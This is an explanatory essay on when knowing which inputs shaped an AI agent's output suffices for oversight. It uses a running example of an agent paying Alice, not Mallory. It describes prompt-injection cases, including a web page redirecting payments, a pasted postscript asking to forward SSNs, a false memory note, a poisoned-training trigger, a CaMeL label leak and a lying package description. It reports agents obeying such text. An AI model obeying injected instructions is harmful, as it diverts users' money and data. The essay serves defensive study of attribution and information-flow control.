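# When knowing an output's input provenance is enough for oversight and when content matters

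## What is the difference between where an output came from and what it says?

People who oversee an AI system can investigate an output in two ways. They can find out where it came from, meaning which messages, documents, tool results or training examples shaped it. Or they can read the output and the material behind it, and judge whether the output is true and whether anybody asked for it. These two kinds of evidence are easy to treat as one because they are often available together, but they are evidence about different things.

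A small payment can illustrate the difference. A user asks an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a search engine or a bank's payment system, to send Alice the 40 dollars he owes her. He does not give her account number, so the agent queries a banking tool, which returns one. The agent also opens a web page that instructs AI assistants to send the money to Mallory instead. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses payments like this one in a controlled experiment, and is the source of Alice, Mallory and the missing account number.

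Suppose the overseer has a complete record of the sources, which lists the user's message, the tool's reply and the web page in the order they reached the agent. A detailed record would also show that the digits in the transfer were copied from the tool's reply, or that the name in the payee field matches a string on the web page. If the payee's name came from a web page, the overseer has grounds to stop the transfer without knowing who Mallory is.

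The record isn't enough to answer questions that depend on what the text means. For example, the bank's reply may list two Alices, and the agent may have copied the wrong one's number. The money would then go to a stranger, even though the number was copied exactly from the right source. Or the web page may be Alice's own, with "Mallory" as the business name she uses to take payments. Finding out requires reading the reply, the page and the request.

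Provenance here means the record or measurement of which inputs an output came from, regardless of what they say. A content check interprets the meaning of an input, an output or an internal state of the model. A check is provenance-only if its verdict would stay the same when the text changed but its sources and their effects did not. For example, the rule "block any transfer whose payee came from a web page" is provenance-only because it blocks the transfer whether the payee is Mallory, Bob or Alice herself. The rule "block any transfer to someone the user did not mean to pay" is a content check because applying it requires understanding the request.

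In discussions of AI, "provenance" can also refer to watermarks and signed metadata that help people tell whether a model made a picture or a text. Input provenance is a separate subject. In the payment example, everyone knows that a model produced the transfer order, and the question is what inputs went into it.

### One stream of tokens, and an older input

The source of an instruction can be hard to establish in a language model, though it need not be in a database. A programmer can use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from data supplied by outsiders, so the database never runs that data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token and makes no internal distinction between data and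 instructions. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, names five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer, user, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for whatever a program sends back. Before the model processes the messages, software converts the list into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special tokens to mark the structure. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, shows the conversion for two models built on the same base. One uses a pair of markers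 around each user message, and the other uses a tag naming the speaker. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

For the payment, the model receives the request, the account lookup and the web page as a single sequence of tokens, separated by role markers. The model learned to follow these markers in training, but it does not have to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds rather than from its label. The application's own list of messages avoids this weakness because it records that a line came from a web page, even if the line sounds like the user.

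Even so, a role marks the channel through which text arrived, which may not show who wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The whole message carries the user role, so the role alone gives the model no reason to question the postscript. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether the user really meant the postscript.

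Training data reaches the model before anything in the stream does. Developers first train a model on a huge corpus of text, as Hugging Face describes, and then often fine-tune it on example conversations. Each round of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, but the weights don't record which documents changed them. Suppose an attacker had planted training conversations in which the assistant alters account numbers whenever a request contains the word "owes". The log of Alice's payment would list an honest user and an uncompromised banking tool, but not the cause of the wrong transfer.

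### Influence, authority and support

"Where did this come from?" can be a question about influence, authority or support. An input's influence is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered that input. A source, such as the user, has authority if it has the right to decide what the system does. A source supports a claim if what it says gives a reason to accept the claim.

Even when a payment goes well, the choice of recipient and the account number come from different inputs. The user chooses to pay Alice, and the banking tool supplies her account number. That number has to influence the transfer, since the agent can't make one without it. But as Ahad and colleagues point out, supplying the number doesn't give the tool the right to choose the recipient.

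AI companies write this distinction into their rules for models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave tool messages and quoted text "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction delegated some to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users as "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to. The model should treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information to consider, but it need not obey them.

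Authority and support can even favour opposite parties. Suppose the user adds from memory that Alice's account ends in 4417, but the bank's record shows 7714. The user decides who gets the money, but the bank's record is better evidence of the account number. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a study of how models treat untrusted text, notes that search results and program output are often more reliable about the world than the user is. It speculates that models learn this in training, and that this partly explains why the intended ranking of instruction sources sometimes came out inverted in its tests.

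A source can also support an output without influencing it. If a bank statement in the user's files shows Alice's account number, it supports the claim that the number is hers, even if the agent never opened the file. Similarly, an instruction can have full authority without influencing the output. If the user had added "never send more than 500 dollars", the agent would have to follow that limit, but deleting it would not change a 40-dollar transfer.

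If the agent obeys the remaining line, the one about Mallory, that line has had influence without authority or support. This is prompt injection, in which text in material an AI system reads makes it follow someone other than its user. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives through a tool, web page or file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an authorisation bypass, in which the agent mistakes incoming data for an instruction that carries the user's authority.

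*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds a framework on the difference between what influenced an output and what supports it. In its terms, execution provenance is the full picture of an agent's run, a graph whose nodes are artifacts, such as a request or a retrieved page, and events, such as a tool call, and whose links record how each bears on the others. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph that keeps links about content, such as support and contradiction, and links from a text to a later one that copies or summarises it, but drops causal links. It also adds tentative links wherever content could have flowed from a source to a claim and nobody has yet judged whether the source supports the claim. Neither the full graph nor the evidence view can replace the other, because two quite different runs can share the same evidence view,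 and a complete list of causes doesn't show whether any of them was a good reason.

Each relation in the survey has its own test. The log shows whether a step *used* a document, meaning that the software supplied it. Testing whether the step *depended on* the document requires establishing what would have happened without it, for instance by removing it and running the step again. A step may use ten documents and depend on only one. To test whether the document *supports* a claim, a third party, who doesn't need to know anything about the run, reads both and judges whether the document, taken as given, makes the claim sufficiently more credible. The people who run the test have to decide in advance how much is sufficient. More detailed logging does not help with the last two relations, because even a log of every token would show only use.

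The survey's most telling case is a false memory item that causes an action without justifying it. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, but an attacker has added a note that the user paid Mallory last month, and the agent reads it and pays Mallory. The note caused the payment but gave no reason for it, since even a real payment to Mallory last month would hardly show that the user wants to pay Mallory now.

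The test for support takes a source's content as given, so the note does not fail it for being false. Had the note given a wrong account number for Alice, it would count as supporting the transfer. A judge of support would then approve the payment, and the money would go to the wrong account. A reader therefore has to decide separately whether a source supports a claim and whether the source is right.

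Wang and colleagues define nine relations, but none specifically for authorisation. They mention that they may need to add an explicit link from an action to the policy that permitted it. The omission matters a good deal for the payment, because the user's permission is what distinguishes paying Alice from paying Mallory.

### Why an overseer would like provenance to be enough

One reason to rely on a list of sources, even though it leaves so much open, is that it takes little work to produce and check. The software that runs an agent already handles every tool call and reply, so it can write the log as a by-product, and comparing a source label with a rule requires neither a human reader nor a second model. However, the log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, and measuring a source's influence on the output takes more work.

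A larger advantage of checking provenance is that nobody has to judge what the text means. Human annotators disagree about whether a source supports a claim. A model doing the same job has to read the hostile page, which exposes it to the same attack. Filters that look for suspicious wording are weaker still. David C warns against relying on blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase the attack endlessly, and recommends putting more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. One such rule, which the article takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers has no access to the payment tool, whatever the emails contain.

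Overseers also sometimes face material that nobody available can evaluate, such as a proof too long for any reviewer to check or a large program in unfamiliar code. They can still establish who supplied it and what it later affected.

How much overseers can learn from provenance alone is a practical question in at least four tasks. Detecting prompt injection means noticing when text in a page, file or tool result, rather than the user, is steering an agent. Tracing data poisoning means working back from a model's bad behaviour to the training examples planted to cause it. Checking citations means finding out whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it (citation correctness) and whether the model relied on that source in making the claim (citation faithfulness). Detecting deception means finding out whether a model is misleading people, which it can do even when every document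 it drew on was accurate.

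## How can one find out which inputs shaped an output?

Someone who wants to know what shaped the transfer to Alice can consult a record or run an experiment. The record consists of logs and source labels, which tag pieces of data with their origin and how far to trust them. It shows what could have affected the transfer, because it covers everything the agent had read by then. An experiment changes one of those inputs to estimate its actual effect. Records tend to include inputs that had no effect, while experiments can miss an input that mattered.

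### How labels spread

Information-flow control is a security method that carries source labels through a computation and blocks forbidden flows. Its central rule is that an output takes the combined label of everything that went into it:

label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The symbol ⊔, called the join, keeps the most restrictive label for each property being tracked. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember things between requests, applies this rule to secrecy and trust together, so an output is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one. The join also includes the label of whatever determined that the step would run.

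Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice and find out when her café opens on Saturday. The agent reads three things in turn.

| Step | What the agent reads | Label of that text | Agent's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| 2 | The bank's reply, with Alice's account number | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential |
| 3 | The café's web page | untrusted, public | untrusted, confidential |

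Whatever the agent produces after step 3 counts as both untrusted and confidential. If it sends the money now, the transfer is untrusted, although the payee came from the user and the number from the bank. If it reports the opening hours, the report is confidential, although anyone can read them on the café's page. If the agent had paid Alice before opening the page, the same transfer would have kept its trusted label. If the agent saves a note about the payment, the note gets the bad label, and so does every later session that reads it.

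Security researchers call this label creep. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often avoid it by tracing each variable through the code to confirm that the opening hours never affect the payee. A language model has no such code to trace, because it processes all the text in its context together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google and several universities, treats separating these flows inside a model as an unsolved research problem. In the meantime, designers combine the labels of all inputs that may have influenced the output, as *Flowsh* (2026) does for agents that work through a command line. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this kind of rule as sound, meaning it misses no flow, but possibly too conservative.

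Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whether a better arrangement of agents could keep the labels contained, using a simulator with no language model. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among five agents and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. This share was lower in networks with more direct links between agents (its rank correlation with link density was −0.96), because messages passed through fewer intermediaries, each of which would have picked up the label. Using more agents also helped, but created many more links to monitor. Labels kept spreading even when every agent could send its results straight to the agents that needed them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

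The combined label is usually about right for a single run of a model. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts in open-source programs, where the software fills slots in a template with inputs such as a user's query or a retrieved document, and found that only 12–14% of the slots had no visible effect on the output. The label is less reliable over long chains of steps, because one irrelevant input is enough to change it and nothing later changes it back.

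### Removing one input at a time

The simplest experiment is leave-one-out ablation, in which the tester deletes one source and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. The model doesn't have to write a new response. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation, so it can score the response it already gave, R, with the full context C and then with source i missing:

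score(i) = log p(R | query, C) − log p(R | query, C without i)

In the café example, deleting the web page would hardly change the probability of the transfer, so the page would score about zero even though it changed the whole run's label. Without the bank's reply, the model would have to guess the account number, so the reply would score high.

Scoring each sentence by deleting it and rerunning the model takes 201 runs for a context of 200 sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this computation with three shortcuts. They reuse the computation for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work. They delete whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. They also use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. On models of around 70 billion parameters, some combinations of these shortcuts ran at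 least 300 times faster and stayed closer to the true leave-one-out scores than earlier methods did. The paragraph shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and in their tests the correlation between the two was 0.97.

### Two documents with the same fact

Leave-one-out fails when sources repeat each other. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.1 when it has no documents, and with probability 0.9 when it has document A, document B or both. For simplicity, this example scores a document by how much the probability, rather than its logarithm, drops when the document is removed. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so A and B each score 0. But removing both lowers it by 0.8, so the documents do matter. AttriBoT's paragraph shortcut also fails here, because the individual scores add up to 0 while the joint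 score is 0.8.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the documents could arrive. If A arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. If A arrives after B, it adds nothing. The average is 0.4, and by symmetry B also gets 0.4. For n sources, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

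where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources and v is the probability of the response given that set. With two documents the sets are "nothing" and "the other document", each with a weight of one half. The scores always add up to the total effect, here 0.8.

A leave-one-out score of zero means that the rest of the context would have led to the same output without the source, but the model may still have relied entirely on that source. The Shapley value divides credit among sources, so if ten pages repeat the same claim and any one of them is enough, each scores only 0.08. Someone who flags only high-scoring pages could therefore miss a false claim that an attacker had planted on many pages.

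### Random deletions and a linear model

The number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added source, so nobody computes Shapley values exactly for a long prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of context attribution, which means scoring the parts of a prompt by their influence on the response, that needs less computation. The method splits the context into sentences and randomly keeps or drops each one. For each shortened context, it records the probability p of the original response and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. After a few dozen runs, it fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the model is its score.

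ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sources. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. In tests on question answering and news summaries with two small models, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods.

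In the two-document example, the method gives A and B equal weights of about 2.2 when fitted to all four combinations of documents without a LASSO penalty. It therefore identifies both documents, whereas leave-one-out identified neither. But a linear model only adds effects, so it cannot represent the fact that either document makes the other unnecessary. It predicts probabilities of 0.25 with no document, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, while the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

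*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different strategy for long contexts, eliminating groups of texts until only the few most influential texts remain. To find the top five of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group as a unit, keeps the best five groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every remaining group holds a single text, which takes about six rounds.

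Wang and colleagues also change how the scores combine. If the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie, the sentence "Alice is taller than Bob" adds little by itself but a lot once "Bob is taller than Charlie" is present, so averaging over all orders dilutes its score. TracLLM averages only the largest gains, for example the top fifth. In the two-document example, this would give A and B 0.8 each, the full effect. The scores no longer add up to the total effect, but a source can still score high when other inputs repeat it. In a test with false passages planted in the collection a question-answering system searched, TracLLM found 89% of them.

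### How often sources repeat each other

Real documents often repeat facts. A company's report may give the same figure in a chart, in the text beside it and in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long illustrated documents. They found that for 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark, a needed fact also appeared outside the places the benchmark's annotators had marked. An independent review suggested the true share was closer to a third.

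They then covered the marked passage with a grey box and asked the question again, with a copy still in view. Of the answers that had been right at first, 41–56% stayed right after this but not after they covered every known copy. The range covers four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, with 25 to 32 answers each. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on such cases, the marked passage got about a third of the score it would get without copies, and all the copies together got about a full score.

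Covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but no choice of what to cover shows which copy the model read. Covering every copy also requires finding them, so this test of influence relies partly on checking content. Yuan and colleagues tried covering every block of text that contained the key figure, but a string such as "41%" turns up in unrelated sentences, and only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies. Having a model judge whether each block stated the same fact raised this to 61%.

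The model's weights can also hold a copy, which a tester cannot remove by editing the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked multiple-choice questions, supplying three passages from that collection and three from elsewhere, and compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. After fine-tuning, scores from the first three methods shifted downwards, since the models no longer needed much of the text. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% for guessing, and on the two smaller models no choice of threshold did noticeably better. A low score alone therefore does not show whether a passage is irrelevant or the model already knew what it says.

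The same experiments roughly show how accurate the older methods are when nothing interferes. ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random deletions best overall, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97. TracLLM did worse on that measure but was usually best at picking the passages a model needed to answer correctly. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours methods built on a similar idea.

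### Faster and longer-range methods

Some methods, such as the one in *GIF* (2026), slightly change the model's internal representation of an input instead of deleting text, then measure how much the output probabilities shift. Xu and colleagues prove that such signals shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model chose. At 99% confidence, the signal falls to a hundredth, even if the input determined the model's choice. This is a practical problem because one of the models they tested was at least that confident in about a fifth of its outputs.

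Their own tool, Sightline, replays a finished run once and reads the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Since a model can attend to an input without using it, Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use. On programs it had not been trained on, it was the most accurate of the methods they compared, scoring 81 to 87 out of 100 on a measure that gives used and unused inputs equal weight, and it took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per run. They also tested inputs that repeated each other, using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random used input above a random unused one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Sightline scored 0.99 or higher, and leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.69.

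This speed makes it practical to combine measurement with labels. When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it ruled out 44–66% of those that did not. In an agent under information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack succeeded. However, I would not rely heavily on the 1% miss rate against an adversary.

The guarantee holds on average and assumes that new inputs resemble those used for calibration, but an attacker can choose text that does not.

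*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes another way to combine the two, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. Their system estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, because the model received no other input.

Leave-one-out needs a run for every piece of the prompt, so very long prompts require many runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out score to within about ε with on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs, regardless of prompt length, provided the model responds smoothly enough as text fades out. They tested it on only twelve short passages with a small model, as a proof of concept. Because the algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, it would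 also give A and B about zero.

Agents add another kind of repetition by restating what they read. If an agent summarises a web page and later acts on the summary, deleting the page from the finished transcript has little effect on that action because the summary remains. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that promises a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation and has no bearing on the insurance. Tokengeist instead takes the three highest-scoring earlier messages and traces what shaped any that the assistant wrote, repeating this until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. In this example, it reaches the health reason the user had given for cancelling.

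Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models wrote most of the reference answers and people checked a sample, so the figures measure agreement with a careful reading of the transcript more than agreement with what happened inside the model.

### What a score leaves open

Every influence score compares the response with some alternative that the tester chooses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text being tested, but note that they could have replaced it with a placeholder. Liaw and colleagues gradually reduce the model's attention to the text, and remark that there is no consensus on how to do this.

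How the tester alters an input can change the finding. Suppose the café's page contains the line about Mallory and the agent obeys it. If the tester deletes the line, the agent pays Alice, and if the tester changes the name to Bob, the agent pays Bob. But if the tester replaces the line with a reworded instruction that still names Mallory, the payment stays the same and the original wording appears to have had no influence. Removing text can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the text's content. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines of the same total area, 3.7–10.1% of answers changed.

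A high score also doesn't show that the influence was proper. The planted line scores high when the output is a payment to Mallory, just as the user's request does when the output is a payment to Alice.

In tests with prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. However, those tests started from responses that an attack had already corrupted, and some source also ranks first in a harmless response. A person then inspects the top-ranked sources.

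## When is knowing the sources enough in principle?

Even a perfect influence score leaves some questions about an output unanswered. Provenance is enough to answer a question only if all cases with the same provenance have the same right answer. If two cases share a provenance but have different right answers, a rule that uses only provenance gives both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

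The bank's reply listing two Alices creates such a pair. If the agent copies the first account number, the record is the same whether the first Alice is the user's friend or a stranger. A rule that approves the payment to the friend therefore also approves one to the stranger.

Deciding at random doesn't help. If a rule approves payments with this record with probability p, it wrongly pays the stranger with probability p and wrongly refuses to pay the friend with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves this for an agent that cannot tell a legitimate request from an attack. The theorem covers everything the agent can observe, including text, but the proof also works for a rule that has only a provenance record. The theorem does not show that every deployment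 has such indistinguishable pairs, and extra verification can separate a pair. With the two Alices, the agent could ask the user for the last four digits of the account.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to choose between two packages in a public registry. The publisher of one package adds a false sentence to its description, saying that the rival package is no longer maintained. This claim is hard to tell apart by source from an honest list of features, because both arrive through the same lawful channel and the agent has good reason to consider both. One agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases, although some other models never did. Adding a valid digital signature only reduced this to 69, because a signature shows who published a package, not whether the publisher is right about a competitor.

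The result of the test depends on how detailed the record is. An overseer can tell whether the number came from the bank or a web page only if the record names the tool that supplied it. But no record of where the number came from would show which Alice the user knows.

### How many errors are unavoidable?

One bad pair does not make provenance useless, because the pair may be rare. The lowest error rate that any provenance-only rule can reach is

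floor = Σ min[ P(r, acceptable), P(r, unacceptable) ]

where the sum runs over every possible provenance record r, and P(r, acceptable) is the share of all cases that have record r and are acceptable. The best rule gives each record the verdict that is right more often, so it errs on the smaller share. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

Suppose a tool supplied the account number for 1,000 payments, of which the user authorised 990 and an attacker hijacked 10. If the record shows only that the number came from a tool, a rule based on it must pass all 1,000 or block all 1,000. Passing them all makes the fewest errors, 10 in 1,000, so a rule can be 99% accurate without stopping any attacks. Blocking them all is better only if a missed attack does more harm than 99 wrongly blocked payments.

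A more detailed record can help even when it does not lower the floor on errors. Suppose the log also shows that 200 of the payments, including 9 of the 10 hijacked ones, came after the agent had opened an outside web page. Authorised payments still outnumber hijacked ones in both groups, by 191 to 9 and by 799 to 1, so the floor is still 10 errors. But blocking the group of 200 is now worthwhile if passing a hijacked payment is more than about 21 times as bad as blocking an authorised one. If it is 50 times as bad, passing everything does as much harm as 500 wrong blocks, while blocking the group reduces this to 241.

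These figures assume that the mix of cases stays the same, but attackers can change it. Once they learn that a rule passes every account number from a tool, they have a reason to plant their own numbers in tool results, and the 10 hijacked payments could become 500. Against an adversary, whether a bad pair exists therefore matters more than how often it occurs today.

### A property that concerns only sources

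Some security properties have no bad pairs because they are defined in terms of sources. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the standard example, noninterference, which requires that changing an untrusted or secret input leaves the protected output unchanged.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition as a procedure. Each action belongs to a domain, such as a group of users, and a policy lists which domains may affect which others. To check a domain v, one takes a sequence of actions, deletes ("purges") every action from a domain that must not affect v, and runs the system on what remains. The system is secure if, for every domain v and every possible sequence,

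output to v after the full sequence = output to v after the purged sequence

In the payment example, the domains could be the user, the bank, the café's web page and the payment tool. The policy could be that the page must not affect the payment tool. The purge deletes the page and keeps the user's request and the bank's reply. The agent passes if the payment tool receives the same order with and without the page. The purge depends only on who issued an action, so it deletes the page whether it contains opening hours or an instruction to pay Mallory.

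A single run cannot show that a system has this property. Suppose the user and the page both tell the agent to send the money to Alice, and it does. The agent may have ignored the page, or it may pay whomever the page names. The log could look the same either way, and telling them apart requires a run with a different page. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that noninterference is a property of a system's whole set of runs, because whether one run is allowed depends on what happens in another. By contrast, one run is enough to break a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file", so an overseer can check each log separately.

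The ablations in the previous section compare only a few runs in this way, but labels can cover all runs. If every step follows the join rule, an output with a trusted label cannot have depended on an untrusted input. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a theorem of this kind in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* for LLMBDA, a small programming language for AI agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their theorem covers agents that write and run their own code. It compares the probabilities of outputs, because language models' outputs are random, and excludes what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

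Such a guarantee holds only if the labels are complete. Garby and colleagues describe a gap in CaMeL, an agent design that tracks labels through code the model writes. Suppose an account balance is secret, and a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false in a branch that runs only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, that branch never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email that value to an attacker. A loop outside the labelled code that retries failed attempts can also leak a secret. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, and an attacker who can keep triggering retries can extract the rest.

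If labels are complete, a trusted label on a payment is enough to show that no untrusted source changed it. An untrusted label is only a reason to look more closely. It may be the result of label creep, as with the café's opening hours. Real influence can also be harmless, since a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants the invoice to set the amount.

Noninterference can also require information to take a particular route. In one of Rushby's examples, the body of a message may reach the network only through an encryption device. He notes that specifying what the device must do is a separate problem. A developer could require all text from web pages to pass through a reviewer before it can affect a payment, but the reviewer would still have to read the text.

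### Deciding in advance whether a tool needs checks

Overseers would often like to inspect a tool once and then let agents use it freely. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this, using an argument closely related to the matched-pair test. Its example is an email skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions. The code sends whatever text the model writes, and the instructions tell the model what to write. In the safe version the model fills in a fixed template, and in the leaking version it copies a password or other credential from its context. Both versions have the same code and interface, so inspecting those cannot distinguish them.

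The theorem concerns a gate that uses evidence from before the skill runs to decide whether to keep checking what it sends. The gate is sound if a change in a secret can never change what the skill sends by more than a small tolerance. The theorem has two conditions:

- The evidence leads to the same judgment on a safe variant and a leaking variant.
- An attacker can create a situation in which the leaking variant leaks more than the tolerance allows.

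If both hold, a sound gate that relies only on this evidence must keep the checks on for both variants. This is because the same judgment leads to the same decision, and removing the checks would let the leaking variant leak.

Soundness rules out skipping a needed check, so the remaining error is to put users of the safe skill through checks they don't need. The theorem also applies to methods that read the instructions, if they miss a change in wording that alters the meaning. It does not apply when the evidence distinguishes the variants. For example, Li and colleagues show that removing the checks is safe for a function if neither its code nor the model's choice of inputs depends on the secret. The email skill doesn't meet this condition, because the model composes the message from a context that may contain the password. Their system therefore checks each call just before it runs, when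 the message is available.

### The same words from a different source

Reading the text alone can also fail, because the same words can come from different sources. "Send 40 dollars to Mallory" is an order if the user types it and an injection if it comes from a web page. A check that uses only the words has to treat both cases the same way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent fails its user if it ignores a real approval and falls for an attack if it relies on an invented one. The researchers also wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause. For instance, one version claims that somebody has already authorised the user's assistant to reply, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two classifiers that read only the emails performed close to chance at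 telling the versions apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. A better classifier could learn to recognise such claims but still couldn't tell from the words whether they were true.

The right response to these emails also depends on what the user has delegated. The agent should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, replied over 97% of the time when the user had allowed it, but also about half the time when the user had not.

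Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured how much a statement's source affects the actions models choose. They kept the task, the statement and its position the same, and changed only a tag marking the statement as a trusted current record or an untrusted outside note. In one task, the agent should arrange an exchange, but the added statement says to cancel the order. Only a trusted source had the right to make that change. Across 450 tasks, switching the tag changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% where it supported it. An untrusted competing statement still lowered the models' scores for the correct action about half as much as a trusted one did. The tag was only text in the prompt, so these results do not show how well a system would do if it enforced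 labels outside the model.

Some questions require knowing both the source and what it said. The maintainer of a software package may announce that it is frozen, but Louck and colleagues argue that a competitor has no "standing" to do so. Checking standing requires looking up the publisher in the registry and reading the announcement to see which package it is about, but not finding out whether the announcement is true. When they only told the model who was speaking, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. Using the standing check to decide where to intervene stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check does not catch a publisher who lies about its own package.

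### What a task needs for provenance to be enough

Knowing the sources is enough only if the right answer depends solely on where the inputs came from and what effect they had, and someone can say beforehand which sources may decide what. Specifying this is easy when the user names the payee, but harder when the user delegates the choice. If the user says "add one dependency", the package name can come only from the registry. Louck and colleagues point out that requiring the user to supply the name makes the task impossible, while accepting any name from the registry also accepts the attacker's package. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, lets outside text settle the details of a task but not redefine it. This requires judging whether the text justifies the action.

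The record must also cover every route by which something could affect the output, including training if planted examples are a concern. Attackers must not be able to alter the record or take over a trusted source. If an attacker changes the bank's own data, the account number will be wrong even though it came from the expected tool. Louck and colleagues quote this limitation from the paper on AuthGraph, a system that checks which tool supplied each value in an agent's action.

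Whether provenance is enough also depends on what the overseer will do with the verdict. In the example of the 1,000 payments, the source of the account number is a poor reason to refuse a payment or accuse anyone of an attack, because 99% of the payments with that source are authorised. It may be a good enough reason to ask the user to confirm the payee. Stopping 10 thefts may be worth asking 990 unnecessary questions that take a few seconds each, provided that users keep reading them. The user then makes the judgment about meaning that the provenance record can't settle. An investigator looking into a theft needs even less, since a list of the tools that supplied the account number shows where to start looking.

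## Can source labels stop prompt injection without reading the text?

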